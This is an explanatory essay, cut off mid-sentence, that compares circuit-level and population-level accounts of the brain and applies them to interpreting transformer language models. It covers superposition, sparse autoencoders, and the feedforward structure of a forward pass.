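# How transformers differ from brains, and what that does to neuroscience models of interpretability

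## Two ways of explaining a brain, and how interpretability adopted them

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by what happens inside it. Today it mainly studies large language models, which are networks that produce text piece by piece. Nearly all of them are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. Training, not a programmer, creates the procedures inside such a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the output is good, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the numbers do. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem for over a century, and interpretability researchers have borrowed their tools, their vocabulary and their convictions about what a finished explanation should look like.

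Two of those convictions, the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views, compete. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, the physiologist of the reflex, explains cognition primarily through specific neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it primarily through representational spaces that populations of neurons carry, and movement within or between those spaces. The labels were first paired in 2021, but the disagreement is much older.

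### Explaining first and explaining second

A first-level explainer accounts for a phenomenon directly, while a second-level explainer accounts for a first-level one. Suppose a bridge collapses under a lorry. The weight of the lorry and the strength of the bridge are first-level explainers of the collapse. The grade of the steel is a second-level explainer, because it explains the bridge's strength. Similarly, a Hopfieldian can grant that neurons and synapses produce everything a population does, but hold that they belong in the explanation of the population and not in the explanation of a decision.

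These levels differ from the levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr proposed, though the two are easy to confuse. Marr separated what a system computes, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), neuroscientists and machine learning researchers who want interpretability to adopt Marr's scheme, illustrate it with a cash register. The register computes sums, may represent numbers in decimal or binary, and may be built from mechanical parts or silicon. Both views of cognition, not only the Sherringtonian, cover physical implementation as well as the algorithm. A Sherringtonian's algorithm consists of nodes with weighted connections, and particular cells, synapses and neurotransmitters implement it. A Hopfieldian's algorithm consists of spaces and movements, and the combined activity of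 many cells implements it.

### One decision, told twice

A standard experiment shows the difference. A monkey fixes its gaze on a screen, where two targets appear, followed by a cloud of dots. Most of the dots jump at random while the rest drift together, left or right, and the monkey reports the direction of the drift by looking at one of the targets. Neurons in area MT, a region of visual cortex, respond to the direction and speed of motion. They project to the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where neurons fire increasingly fast as evidence accumulates and peak just before the eyes move.

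A Sherringtonian tells this as a chain of processing steps. Some MT neurons prefer rightward motion and others leftward. An LIP neuron for the rightward choice receives the difference between their firing rates, R and L, and adds it up over time:

x(t) = ∫ (R − L) dt

An opposing LIP neuron does the same with the sign reversed, and whichever total reaches a threshold first determines where the monkey looks. Suppose R is at 30 spikes per second, L is at 20, and the threshold is 5. The decision then takes half a second. If weaker motion lowers R to 25, the decision takes a full second, and monkeys do decide more slowly when the motion is weak. Every term in the account stands for a kind of cell or a connection between cells.

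Later recordings have put this story in dispute. Many LIP neurons don't ramp up, and on single trials the activity can look more like a sudden step than a ramp. The ramp appears when the neurons are combined, as a Hopfieldian would expect. If each recorded neuron has its own axis, the activity of 100 neurons at any moment is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and a trial is a path through that space. In recordings from prefrontal cortex during a similar task, researchers projected these paths onto two axes, one for the eventual choice and one for the strength of the motion. The paths for the two choices separate along the choice axis, and stronger motion pushes a path further along the motion axis. On this view, the path explains the decision. A single MT neuron matters because its firing helps shape the space, and a different sample of neurons from the same population would have produced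 much the same path.

Some explanations combine the two approaches. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, describe classical models of decision-making in which neurons form clusters, with stronger connections within clusters than between them. This wiring gives the network one stable state per choice, and sensory input pushes the network into one of these states, so the models use a circuit diagram to explain a population-level result. The weakness of these models is that they predict that all neurons in a cluster behave alike, whereas recorded neurons often respond to combinations of task variables, a property called mixed selectivity.

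Langdon and colleagues want to combine the two views, and their best example is the fruit fly's sense of direction. The cells that track the fly's heading lie in a ring, and a bump of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. Theorists proposed wiring that would produce such a bump, with excitation between neighbours and inhibition everywhere, more than twenty years before experimenters confirmed it cell by cell. Mice have a ring too, but it is in the patterns of activity across the population, and nobody has found one laid out in the tissue. Models also show that quite different wiring can produce very similar dynamics. A Hopfieldian will say that the ring common to fly and mouse explains the sense of direction. Langdon and colleagues answer that, without the wiring, a ring only describes the activity and gives experimenters little to test.

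### What the dispute is about

Both sides accept that populations of neurons matter. A Sherringtonian can accept that many cells jointly encode a direction, provided each cell has a definite role that its properties and connections give it. A Hopfieldian can accept that grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves about, but argue that a population which learns to track position will develop such cells, so they are among the things to explain. Finding a population code or a selective cell therefore refutes neither view. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tools of neuroscience into single-neuron (Sherringtonian) and population-level (Hopfieldian) methods. This is useful for a catalogue, but it leaves out the level of explanation, since either side can use a recording of a thousand neurons.

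A failure of circuit accounts could count against the Sherringtonian view, and Hopfieldians have looked for one in the exclusive or, the task of picking out things that are A or B but not both. A single layer of linear units cannot do this, but a single cell with a suitable nonlinear response can. If A contributes −1, B contributes +1, and the cell fires when the absolute value of the sum exceeds 0.5, then either input alone makes it fire, while both together cancel. Experimenters have seen responses of this kind in human cortical cells outside the body. The remaining objection is that circuits may need too many cells. If every such distinction needs its own dedicated cell, 1,000 properties require 499,500 cells, one per pair, whereas a population with enough dimensions lets simple readouts draw many distinctions from the same activity.

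Hopfieldians also argue from the content of thoughts, which are about things, can be wrong, and can occur when the thing is absent. The thought that snow is white is not in a node for snow or in a node for white, so a theory that gives content only to single nodes cannot account for it. This argument seems weaker, because Sherringtonians who accept population codes already reject the premise that only single nodes carry content. The argument from limited resources does not need that premise, and it applies to any network, biological or not, that has to draw many distinctions with few parts.

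### Basins and transformations

The Hopfieldian view contains two claims that are usually made together. The first is that a representation is a basin of attraction, a region of states from which the system settles into the same stable state. The second is that computation means transforming one space into another or moving within one.

The idea of basins goes back to a model that Hopfield published in 1982. *Emergence* (2025), a review of emergent phenomena across the sciences, recounts that he treated neurons like the spins in a magnet, each in state +1 or −1, with a number for the strength of the interaction between each pair. He wanted to explain associative memory, the recall of a whole from a part or a damaged copy. If the network starts in a damaged pattern and each neuron repeatedly responds to the others, the state can settle on the stored pattern. The stored pattern is an attractor,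 and the damaged versions that lead to it make up its basin.

A transformation can happen in one step, whereas basins require a rule that is applied repeatedly to its own output. For example, to reach for something in view, a brain has to turn a position on the retina into angles of the upper arm and forearm, and a suitable mapping does that in one step. Because brains have plenty of feedback, neuroscientists seldom have to say whether their evidence supports the claim about transformations or the claim about basins. For a machine that computes in a single pass, the first claim could be true and the second false.

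### How interpretability took sides

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into parts and connections, openly adopted the circuit template. The Transmitter's *Trading places* compares it to connectomics, the mapping of a nervous system's wiring, and cites a 2020 proposal by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues. They asked what researchers would learn if they were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing every neuron in a network and its connections.

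*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) labelled mechanistic interpretability Sherringtonian, because it explains networks by neurons and circuits, and proposed a rival approach based on the Hopfieldian view. This approach takes representations as the unit of analysis. It looks for directions in a network's activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters the activity along them. The paper's own survey of earlier work includes similar research, such as word vectors whose geometry tracks meaning and experiments that steer a model by adding a vector to its activity. The paper therefore overstates its novelty when it says that the Hopfieldian view had no analogue in machine learning at the time. It was new in presenting such work as a programme with its own account of explanation.

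Zou and colleagues adopted the Hopfieldian view's claim about spaces and transformations, but not its attractors. They summarise the view as representational spaces implemented by patterns of activity across populations. They speak of trajectories through a representation space, but their summary does not mention basins. They also warn the reader not to confuse the Hopfieldian view with Hopfield networks.

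Zou and colleagues argue that a network cannot be purely circuits if it tolerates the removal of whole layers, the successive stages of processing. They also argue that one could in principle derive psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a program from its assembly code, but that this would not necessarily be useful. These arguments support studying representations in their own right, but they do not show that circuits fail to explain networks. Zou and colleagues want research that works up from circuits as well as down from representations.

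The mapping is also inexact. He and colleagues list among the assumptions of mechanistic interpretability that its basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually identify a feature with a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons. A circuit whose nodes are features therefore has a Sherringtonian structure, but its nodes can be the distributed representations that Hopfieldians study.

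### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input.

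Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. They do not replace the vector at a token position; they add to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

Here h(l) is the vector at one position as it enters layer l. If h(l) is (2, 0, 1), the attention heads contribute (0, 1, 0) and the MLP contributes (−1, 0, 3), the next layer receives (1, 1, 4). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Unrolled over the whole stack, the final vector is the initial one plus everything that any layer has added. (In most models the MLP works on the vector after attention has made its addition, and both work on a rescaled copy. The short equation leaves this out.)

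Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that position and from every earlier one. The score for each pair is the dot product of the query and key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The head then converts the scores into positive proportions that sum to one. If there are only two positions, scores of 2 and 0 become proportions of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head averages the positions' value vectors in these proportions and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. The proportions depend on the text, so the same head may draw on different positions in different sentences.

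The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its contribution. Each number between the two multiplications is a "neuron", the unit people have in mind when they compare a transformer with a brain. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A transformer's state can thus change along a depth axis, from layer to layer, and along a token axis, from one position in the text to the next.

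### What the templates carry over from brains

Both templates come from work on systems in which activity persists and feeds back on itself. The LIP neuron adds up evidence over time, and the Hopfield network settles into a stable state. Mineault and colleagues note that recurrence makes many neural systems easier to analyse as dynamical systems, and that transformers have no natural interpretation of that kind. Part of the reason is that each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights. The update equation resembles a rule for moving a state forward in time, but the step from layer 3 to layer 4 follows a different rule from the step after it. Anyone who describes a trajectory in a transformer therefore has to say which axis it runs along and whether the same rule applies at each step.

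The templates also assume a certain kind of wiring. LIP receives input from MT because axons run from one to the other, and areas with no path between them can't influence each other. In a transformer, every component adds to a shared stream from which every later layer takes its input, so the architecture rules out very few connections in advance. Location is also less useful in a transformer. Mineault and colleagues point out that brain cells with similar tuning tend to lie close together, and He and colleagues suggest that biological learning may act more locally and so build more modular structure.

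The units also differ: a biological neuron has rich chemistry and belongs to one of many cell types, whereas an artificial one computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function. He et al. infer that algorithm and implementation may be less distinct in artificial networks. This somewhat weakens the Hopfieldian argument for abstracting away from biochemistry, since a transformer has none.

The contrast is starker in measurement. Neuroscientists work with partial samples and noisy spikes, and a neuron may respond differently when they repeat the same experiment. As of 2024, according to Mineault and colleagues, recordings of nearly every neuron in an animal existed only for the worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish, while the largest recordings in mice reached about a million cells. A researcher with a transformer's weights can read every activation without noise. Some population methods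 exist largely to cope with poor data, and that reason for using them does not apply to transformers. But complete data do not amount to an explanation. The full wiring diagram of *C. elegans* was not enough to explain the worm's behavior, as He and colleagues note.

Interventions in a brain are usually imprecise. Experimenters can damage tissue, stimulate it or silence cells with light, but they have very limited ability to give a circuit a chosen activity pattern. In a transformer, they can replace one activation with its value from another input, push the activity in a chosen direction, or delete a layer and restore it afterwards. Neuroscientists learned to draw conclusions from a few crude manipulations, and those habits need checking in transformers, where manipulations are easy and exact. However, according to theoretical results reported in The Transmitter, a comprehensive account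 of a circuit requires, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty components have just over a million subsets that could be silenced, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real networks may require fewer interventions than the worst case, but researchers with perfect access still have to choose which ones to make.

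## Full access to activations and weights: did measurement limits push neuroscience toward populations?

According to the measurement-limits hypothesis, neuroscientists explain the brain in terms of populations of neurons because they record few neurons, the recordings are noisy, and the synaptic weights are unknown. If these are the only reasons, the Hopfieldian view has little to offer a researcher who can read every activation and weight.

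If measurement limits pushed neuroscience toward populations, the same researchers should return to explaining by single cells and connections if they had every neuron, every weight and no noise. Researchers have reason to pool noisy cells, because averaging 100 cells with independent noise cuts the noise tenfold. Missing cells leave gaps in any circuit diagram. Without the weights, researchers can see that two cells fire together but not whether one drives the other. They can still describe a population's trajectory, because that requires only activity. Population explanations of brains could be correct even if measurement limits led researchers to them.

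### More neurons, more interest in populations

Neuroscientists have had a shortage of recorded neurons. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, reports that their fit used 56 studies and gave a doubling time of 7.4 ± 0.4 years. By 2021 Stevenson had revised the figure to six years, according to xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021). Recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine.

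The circuits behind complex behaviour in mammals contain between a million and a billion neurons, roughly 10,000 to 10 million times as many as the hundred or so captured in a recording. Closing that gap would take about 13 to 23 doublings in the number of neurons recorded at once, which is 100 to 170 years at 7.4 years per doubling, or 80 to 140 years at six. Optical imaging has advanced faster, but it tracks slow calcium signals that blur individual spikes.

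In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) come close to stating the hypothesis that measurement limits pushed neuroscience toward populations. They write that where researchers make large recordings without knowing the connections between the recorded cells, the focus has been on describing the dynamics in a state space. This emphasizes the unknown connections more than the unrecorded cells.

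The field's history fits badly with the part of the hypothesis about missing cells. *The Development and Analysis of Integrated Neuroscience Data* recounts that researchers with single electrodes could ask only how individual neurons respond to stimuli and relate to behaviour. They began asking how neurons interact when electrode arrays and large-scale imaging arrived. The single-electrode era was the least Hopfieldian, though it should have been the most if recording few neurons were enough to make people Hopfieldians.

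Stevenson and Kording's analysis suggests that population methods became more useful as recordings grew. They compared two ways of predicting a neuron's spikes. A model that fits each neuron separately to a stimulus or a movement does not improve when more neurons are recorded, while a model that lets recorded neurons influence one another improves roughly with the logarithm of their number. Musacchio adds their caveat that this improvement occurs in heavily undersampled recordings and should level off once a recording includes most of a neuron's relevant inputs.

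A defender of the hypothesis can reply that populations only become visible once researchers can record a few dozen cells, and that the pressure to study populations is strongest at intermediate access, when researchers can record hundreds of cells but don't know how they are connected. That history seems reasonable to me, but the testable part of the hypothesis is its prediction about full access.

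### How a simple task limits dimensionality

Hopfieldians often point out that the activity of many neurons occupies only a few dimensions. A sceptic may ask whether this would still be true if someone recorded the other 500 million neurons. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) worked out an answer for experiments that average activity over repeated trials, in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*.

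They measure dimensionality with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in the data and the variance μ along each. The participation ratio then gives an effective number of dimensions:

D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give D = 2. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5, because one direction dominates.

Suppose a monkey reaches for a target, and the reach lasts a time T. The pattern of activity across its motor cortex needs some time τ, the autocorrelation time, before it changes appreciably. The trajectory can therefore turn into a new dimension only so many times before the reach ends, and the maximum is proportional to T/τ. If the monkey reaches in all directions, the same reasoning applies to the angle, which covers a range of 2π, with a correlation length Δ over which the pattern stays similar. For K such task variables, each with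 range L and correlation length λ, Gao and colleagues define the neural task complexity:

NTC = C × (L₁ × … × L_K) / (λ₁ × … × λ_K)

Here C is a constant that their theory supplies. For time and angle together it is 2/π, so the formula becomes 4T/(τΔ). They prove that dimensionality cannot exceed this number or the number of recorded neurons, M:

D ≤ min{M, NTC}

One of the two monkeys took 600 milliseconds per reach, with τ = 126 milliseconds and Δ = 1.82 radians, so the bound on dimensionality was 4 × 600 / (126 × 1.82), or about 10.5. The measured dimensionality was 7.1, from 109 recorded units. For the other monkey, the bound was 8.6 and the measured value was 4.6, from 42 units. In both cases, the dimensionality is far below the number of units and fairly close to the bound, so the simplicity of the task and the smoothness of the activity largely explain it. If the unrecorded cells resemble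 the recorded ones, even a recording of all 500 million neurons in the first monkey's motor cortex would have fewer than 10.5 dimensions.

A circuit's dimensionality could be far below both M and the NTC, and only then would a low measurement be evidence of something in the circuit beyond smooth activity and an easy task. Gao and colleagues could drop up to two thirds of one monkey's recorded neurons from the analysis with little effect on dimensionality, whereas analysing shorter stretches of the reach lowered it, as the theory predicted.

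The right number of dimensions does not guarantee the right shape, so they also asked how many neurons are enough to recover a trajectory with a fractional error ε:

M = (K/ε²) × (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃)

N is the number of neurons in the whole circuit, and the c's are constants. Halving the error requires recording four times as many neurons, but making the circuit a thousand times larger only adds a fixed amount to the number required. The formula works if activity is spread across many neurons. If a trajectory runs mostly along the axis of one neuron, a sample that misses that neuron distorts the trajectory badly. The monkey data passed a check for spread-out activity, although the check had to treat the 109 and 42 recorded units as the complete circuit.

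This theory provides the best support for the measurement-limits hypothesis but also weakens it in one respect. A few hundred cells can be enough to recover a population's trajectory, and no comparable guarantee exists for its wiring diagram, so researchers who record only a small share of neurons have good reason to report trajectories. But those trajectories would look much the same if every neuron were recorded, so they are not a product of undersampling.

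The bound also applies to transformers. For a finite set of P separate stimuli, the NTC is P. A researcher who runs 50 prompts through a model and takes one vector of 4,096 numbers from each cannot find more than 50 dimensions, even if the recording is complete. A low-dimensional result from a narrow set of prompts may reflect the prompts rather than the model.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

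Mixed selectivity gives a reason to study populations that does not depend on poor data. Suppose a linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of neurons' activity and applies a threshold, has to compute exclusive or, meaning it must detect when exactly one of two properties, A and B, is present. It can't do this with only one neuron for A and one for B. Adding a third neuron that fires only when both are present solves the problem, because A + B − 2 × (both) equals 1 when exactly one property is present and 0 otherwise. Of the 16 ways to sort the four combinations of A and B into two groups, the readout can produce 14 with the first two neurons and all 16 with the third. The mixing has to be nonlinear, since a neuron that responded to the plain sum of A and B would have added nothing.

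A 2013 analysis used recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember which came first. After a delay, they either recognised the sequence among test sequences or recalled it by looking at the objects in order. The four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

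They then removed ordinary selectivity from the data. For example, they added noise until no neuron's average response distinguished recognition from recall, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. A decoder reading the whole population could still identify which test the monkey was doing, and it became more accurate as the monkey had more to remember.

The dimensionality estimate was the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways a linear readout could sort the conditions into two groups. With both objects in memory, the readout could achieve all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sortings of the 24 conditions, giving a dimensionality of 24. Simulated neurons that each responded to a single variable, with the same amount of noise, gave fewer than eight dimensions, or fewer than 256 sortings.

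In the recall test, the monkeys made enough mistakes to compare correct and error trials for 121 neurons, with 12 conditions. Dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The monkeys had not forgotten the objects on error trials, since a decoder could identify both as accurately as on correct trials. Subtracting the nonlinear part of each neuron's response removed the difference between correct and error trials. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice on a navigation task, where the combination of two cues told the mouse where the reward was. In the retrosplenial cortex, the information per cell about this combination was 86% lower on error trials.

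The evidence has limits. The researchers combined monkey neurons from separate recordings as if they had recorded them together, and they enlarged the population with artificial neurons made by relabelling the objects in real responses. Dimensionality dropped when the monkeys made errors, but the drop may not have caused the errors. Researchers have also found no neurons with nonlinear mixing in some other recordings. Still, the argument concerns what a downstream cell can do with its inputs, so better electrodes would not weaken it.

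These results fit the same theory as the low dimensionality in motor cortex. Although the two groups measured dimensionality differently, the activity in both cases has about as many dimensions as the task allows. With 24 separate conditions, the limit is 24, and the prefrontal recordings reach it.

### A worm with most of its active neurons identified

The hypothesis predicts a return to single cells when measurement limits are lifted, and the worm *C. elegans* comes closer to that condition than any mammal. Researchers can identify each of its 302 neurons by name, and anatomists mapped its wiring decades ago. In *Global Brain Dynamics Embed the Motor Command Sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015), Kato, Kaplan and colleagues imaged the heads of five immobilised worms for 18 minutes each. They detected 107 to 131 neurons per worm and identified most of the active ones.

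Kato and colleagues summarised the result as a population trajectory. Three principal components, computed from the rates of change of the calcium signals, accounted for 65% of the variance. Along these axes, brain activity moved round a cycle whose segments matched the worm's commands to crawl forward, reverse and turn. Earlier researchers had studied a few cells at a time and typically described them as dedicated to particular sensory inputs or movements. Kato and colleagues moved away from that description when they could see activity across the whole head at once, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

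They also used single neurons, dividing the cycle into four phases by the activity of one neuron, AVAL. In freely moving worms, they found that about 90% of reversals came with a detectable rise in the activity of the neuron RIM. They also found that SMDV became active when a worm turned towards its belly after a reversal, but not when it turned towards its back. More recent whole-brain imaging of worms navigating by smell has found specific neurons that fire in a fixed order during each turn. With nearly complete recordings, worm neuroscientists describe both single neurons and populations.

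The worm is not a clean test either. Calcium signals are slow and noisy, the wiring diagram lacks reliable synaptic strengths, and the immobilised worms held some activity patterns longer than crawling worms do. Supporters of the hypothesis can still argue that the decisive data are missing.

### Transformers as the test case

Gao and Ganguli proposed in 2015 to imagine that experimental neuroscience had succeeded completely, and to look at artificial networks to see what would follow. Researchers who study such networks know even the learning rule and the entire training history, yet a meaningful understanding of how the networks work, Gao and Ganguli observed, was still out of reach. (A later study that applied neuroscience methods to a fully known microprocessor met a similar difficulty.)

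Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, was more optimistic, and listed six advantages that he has over a neuroscientist:

1. He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, without noise, and come back to the same neurons later.
2. He has the weights as well as the wiring diagram, so he knows whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly.
3. Networks often use the same weights in many places, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, whereas the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about 1,000 distinct ones.
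4. He can start from random noise and adjust an image until a neuron responds strongly, so that whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron respond more.
5. He can silence neurons, set them to chosen values or edit individual weights.
6. Everyone can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know one particular neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector, and can build on it.

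As a bonus, no animals suffer, although he thinks it worth asking whether artificial networks might at some point deserve moral consideration too.

Olah was writing mainly about image networks, and the list needs some adjustment for transformers. A transformer does reuse its weights, since the same MLP neurons process every token position. But GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers with 49,152 MLP neurons each. That is about 4.7 million neurons, too many to study one by one. Optimising an input is also harder with text, because a word cannot change by a small amount the way a pixel can. Researchers outside the leading companies usually cannot get the weights of those companies' best models.

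The rest of the list is correct, and the access it describes removes every measurement shortage that the hypothesis uses to explain the move to populations. Mechanistic interpretability also began with the Sherringtonian view. The list treats the neuron as the thing to be understood, and the car detector is a clear Sherringtonian example. If poor measurement drove people away from single neurons, these researchers should have kept studying them.

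Within a few years, interpretability researchers moved from studying single neurons to looking for patterns across many neurons. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (ccli, 2026), a neuroscientist's account of a conference at which Olah spoke, quotes Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic as saying that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". They explained that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released a version of its model Claude in which it had strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model turned every conversation to the bridge.

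Interpretability researchers gave up on single neurons even though they could measure every one, so this shift can happen without measurement limits. This is only one case, and such limits may still have played a part in neuroscience. The case also isn't fully independent, because interpretability researchers had borrowed heavily from neuroscience, though they first borrowed the single-neuron template that they were now modifying.

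### More features than dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that are not quite perpendicular. The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons. Give each feature a direction of length one, with 120 degrees between them:

a = (1, 0)
b = (−0.5, 0.87)
c = (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a feature means taking the dot product of its direction with the activity. If only a is present, the activity is (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, because each pair of features interferes by −0.5. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero turns the readings into 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers the correct values of all three features from two neurons.

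The readings become inaccurate when features occur together. With a and b both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so a and b each appear at half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel and the activity is zero. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active. If each of the three occurs independently 5% of the time, two or more occur together about 0.7% of the time, compared with 50% of the time if each occurs half the time.

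The example also shows why perfect recordings do not help a researcher who reads neurons one at a time. The first neuron is at −0.5 when b is present and also when c is present, so the researcher cannot tell b from c even with its exact value. The second neuron resolves the ambiguity, but it also responds to more than one feature.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, and such spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than axes. The mathematics is closely related to that of random projections, which gave Gao and colleagues reason to trust a sample of 109 neurons. In both cases, many points or directions fit into a space with far fewer dimensions with little distortion.

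Superposition and mixed selectivity both produce neurons that respond to several things, so they are easy to confuse. In the monkeys, 237 neurons carried 24 dimensions, and nonlinear mixing added dimensions that a readout could use. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, and mixing is a drawback of fitting them all in. A polysemantic neuron may respond to two unrelated things whose combination is not useful. The argument from mixed selectivity for studying populations therefore does not apply to every polysemantic neuron in a transformer.

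The residual stream gives a further reason not to rely on single coordinates. Apart from details of rescaling, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that write to it and read from it, and get a model with identical outputs but coordinates that mean something else. In the MLP layers, by contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it was an open question whether single neurons would make sense, and often they don't.

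### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that nobody knows in advance, researchers need a way to find them. The sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a large one, became the standard tool. It takes an activation vector x, computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the large model's activation space, and training adjusts everything to reduce

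loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is a penalty that favours reconstructing x from few active features. Researchers fix the columns of W₂ at length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the feature strengths tiny and the columns very long to compensate.

Reducing the penalty can increase the reconstruction error. In the three-feature example, suppose that only a is present and λ is 0.2. A strength of 1 would reconstruct the activity exactly, with a penalty of 0.2. The loss is lowest at a strength of 0.9, where an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18 add up to 0.19. So the autoencoder underestimates the feature's strength even when it has the right direction. Some later versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and fixing how many features may be active, but they still leave some error.

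Reconstruction errors matter at scale. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the researchers replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstruction had left out information that GPT-4 uses.

In 2025 critics questioned whether the features were useful and whether they were real. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did worse at detecting harmful requests with sparse features than with an ordinary linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples. The gap was largest on data unlike the training data, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A group including MIT researchers compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, with some tests using scarce data or wrong labels, and found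 no consistent advantage for the autoencoders.

Other results from 2025 are more directly relevant to the choice of units. Researchers at EleutherAI trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, and only about 30% of the features matched. Another group trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by a first, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". There may be no fact about whether the whole feature or its parts are the true units. Worryingly, automated interpretability scores were also much the same for features from trained transformers and from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

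I think these criticisms seriously weaken the hope that a sparse autoencoder will produce the one correct list of a model's features. They do not justify a return to single neurons, because the linear probe that beat the autoencoders is itself a direction across the whole activation vector. Autoencoders still have one advantage over the probe, since they need no labels and can find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

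Work from 2026 still uses directions. According to ccli, Anthropic researchers found patterns of activity in Claude for concepts such as sadness, calm and anger, and could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening these patterns. The patterns represented the emotion relevant at the current point in the text, and the researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity.

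### Which template sparse features favour

Full access removes the problems of noise, missing neurons and unknown weights, but researchers still have to choose which units to analyze and which inputs to use. Autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features, which suggests that the data alone don't determine the right units. The choice of inputs matters because recording every activation on a narrow set of prompts shows only what the model does on those prompts, just as a perfect neural recording during a simple task shows only the activity that the task evokes.

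Sparse features suit either template, since a direction across many neurons can also serve as a node in a circuit. They look like ready-made nodes because the autoencoder lists them as separate items, but this is partly a result of the method, whose penalty favors descriptions with few active features whether or not the model works that way. An autoencoder with 24 features, one for each condition, might describe the monkeys' prefrontal activity very well, even though the researchers had checked and found that the cells there did not respond to one condition each.

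The example of three features in two dimensions suggests how to tell which view explains a given case. When the features occur one at a time, a diagram with three nodes predicts every reading without the angles between the directions. When a and b occur together, both readings fall to half because their directions are 120 degrees apart, and the diagram doesn't include that angle. How far a Sherringtonian account in terms of features can go therefore depends on how often a model's features are active together and how much they interfere when they are.

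## One forward pass per token, and where a transformer still has recurrence

Complete access to a transformer includes the order in which it computes its activations, which is much simpler than the order of activity in a brain. The model runs one forward pass for each token it produces, and in each pass activity moves once from the first layer to the last. But the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, each depending on the ones before it. A transformer therefore counts as feedforward when a researcher studies a single pass, but not when they study the whole transcript.

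### Why a pass has no loops

Take a model with 80 layers and a prompt of 100 tokens. Count the token vectors as layer 0. Layer 1 computes a new vector at every position, and the one at position 60 depends on the layer-0 vectors at positions 1 to 60. Layer 2 does the same with the vectors from layer 1, and so on up to layer 80, where the vector at position 100 yields the probabilities for token 101. If h(t, l) is the vector at position t after layer l, every step has the form

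h(t, l) = F_l( h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1) )

where F_l is the function that layer l applies. The layer number on the right is always one lower than on the left, so it rises with every step along any route through the computation, and no route can return to its starting point. Mathematicians call such a graph acyclic.

A result from layer 30 at position 60 can therefore reach layer 31 at position 60 or later, but it can't reach layer 5 anywhere. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write the earlier positions' states that are within reach of layer l at position t as

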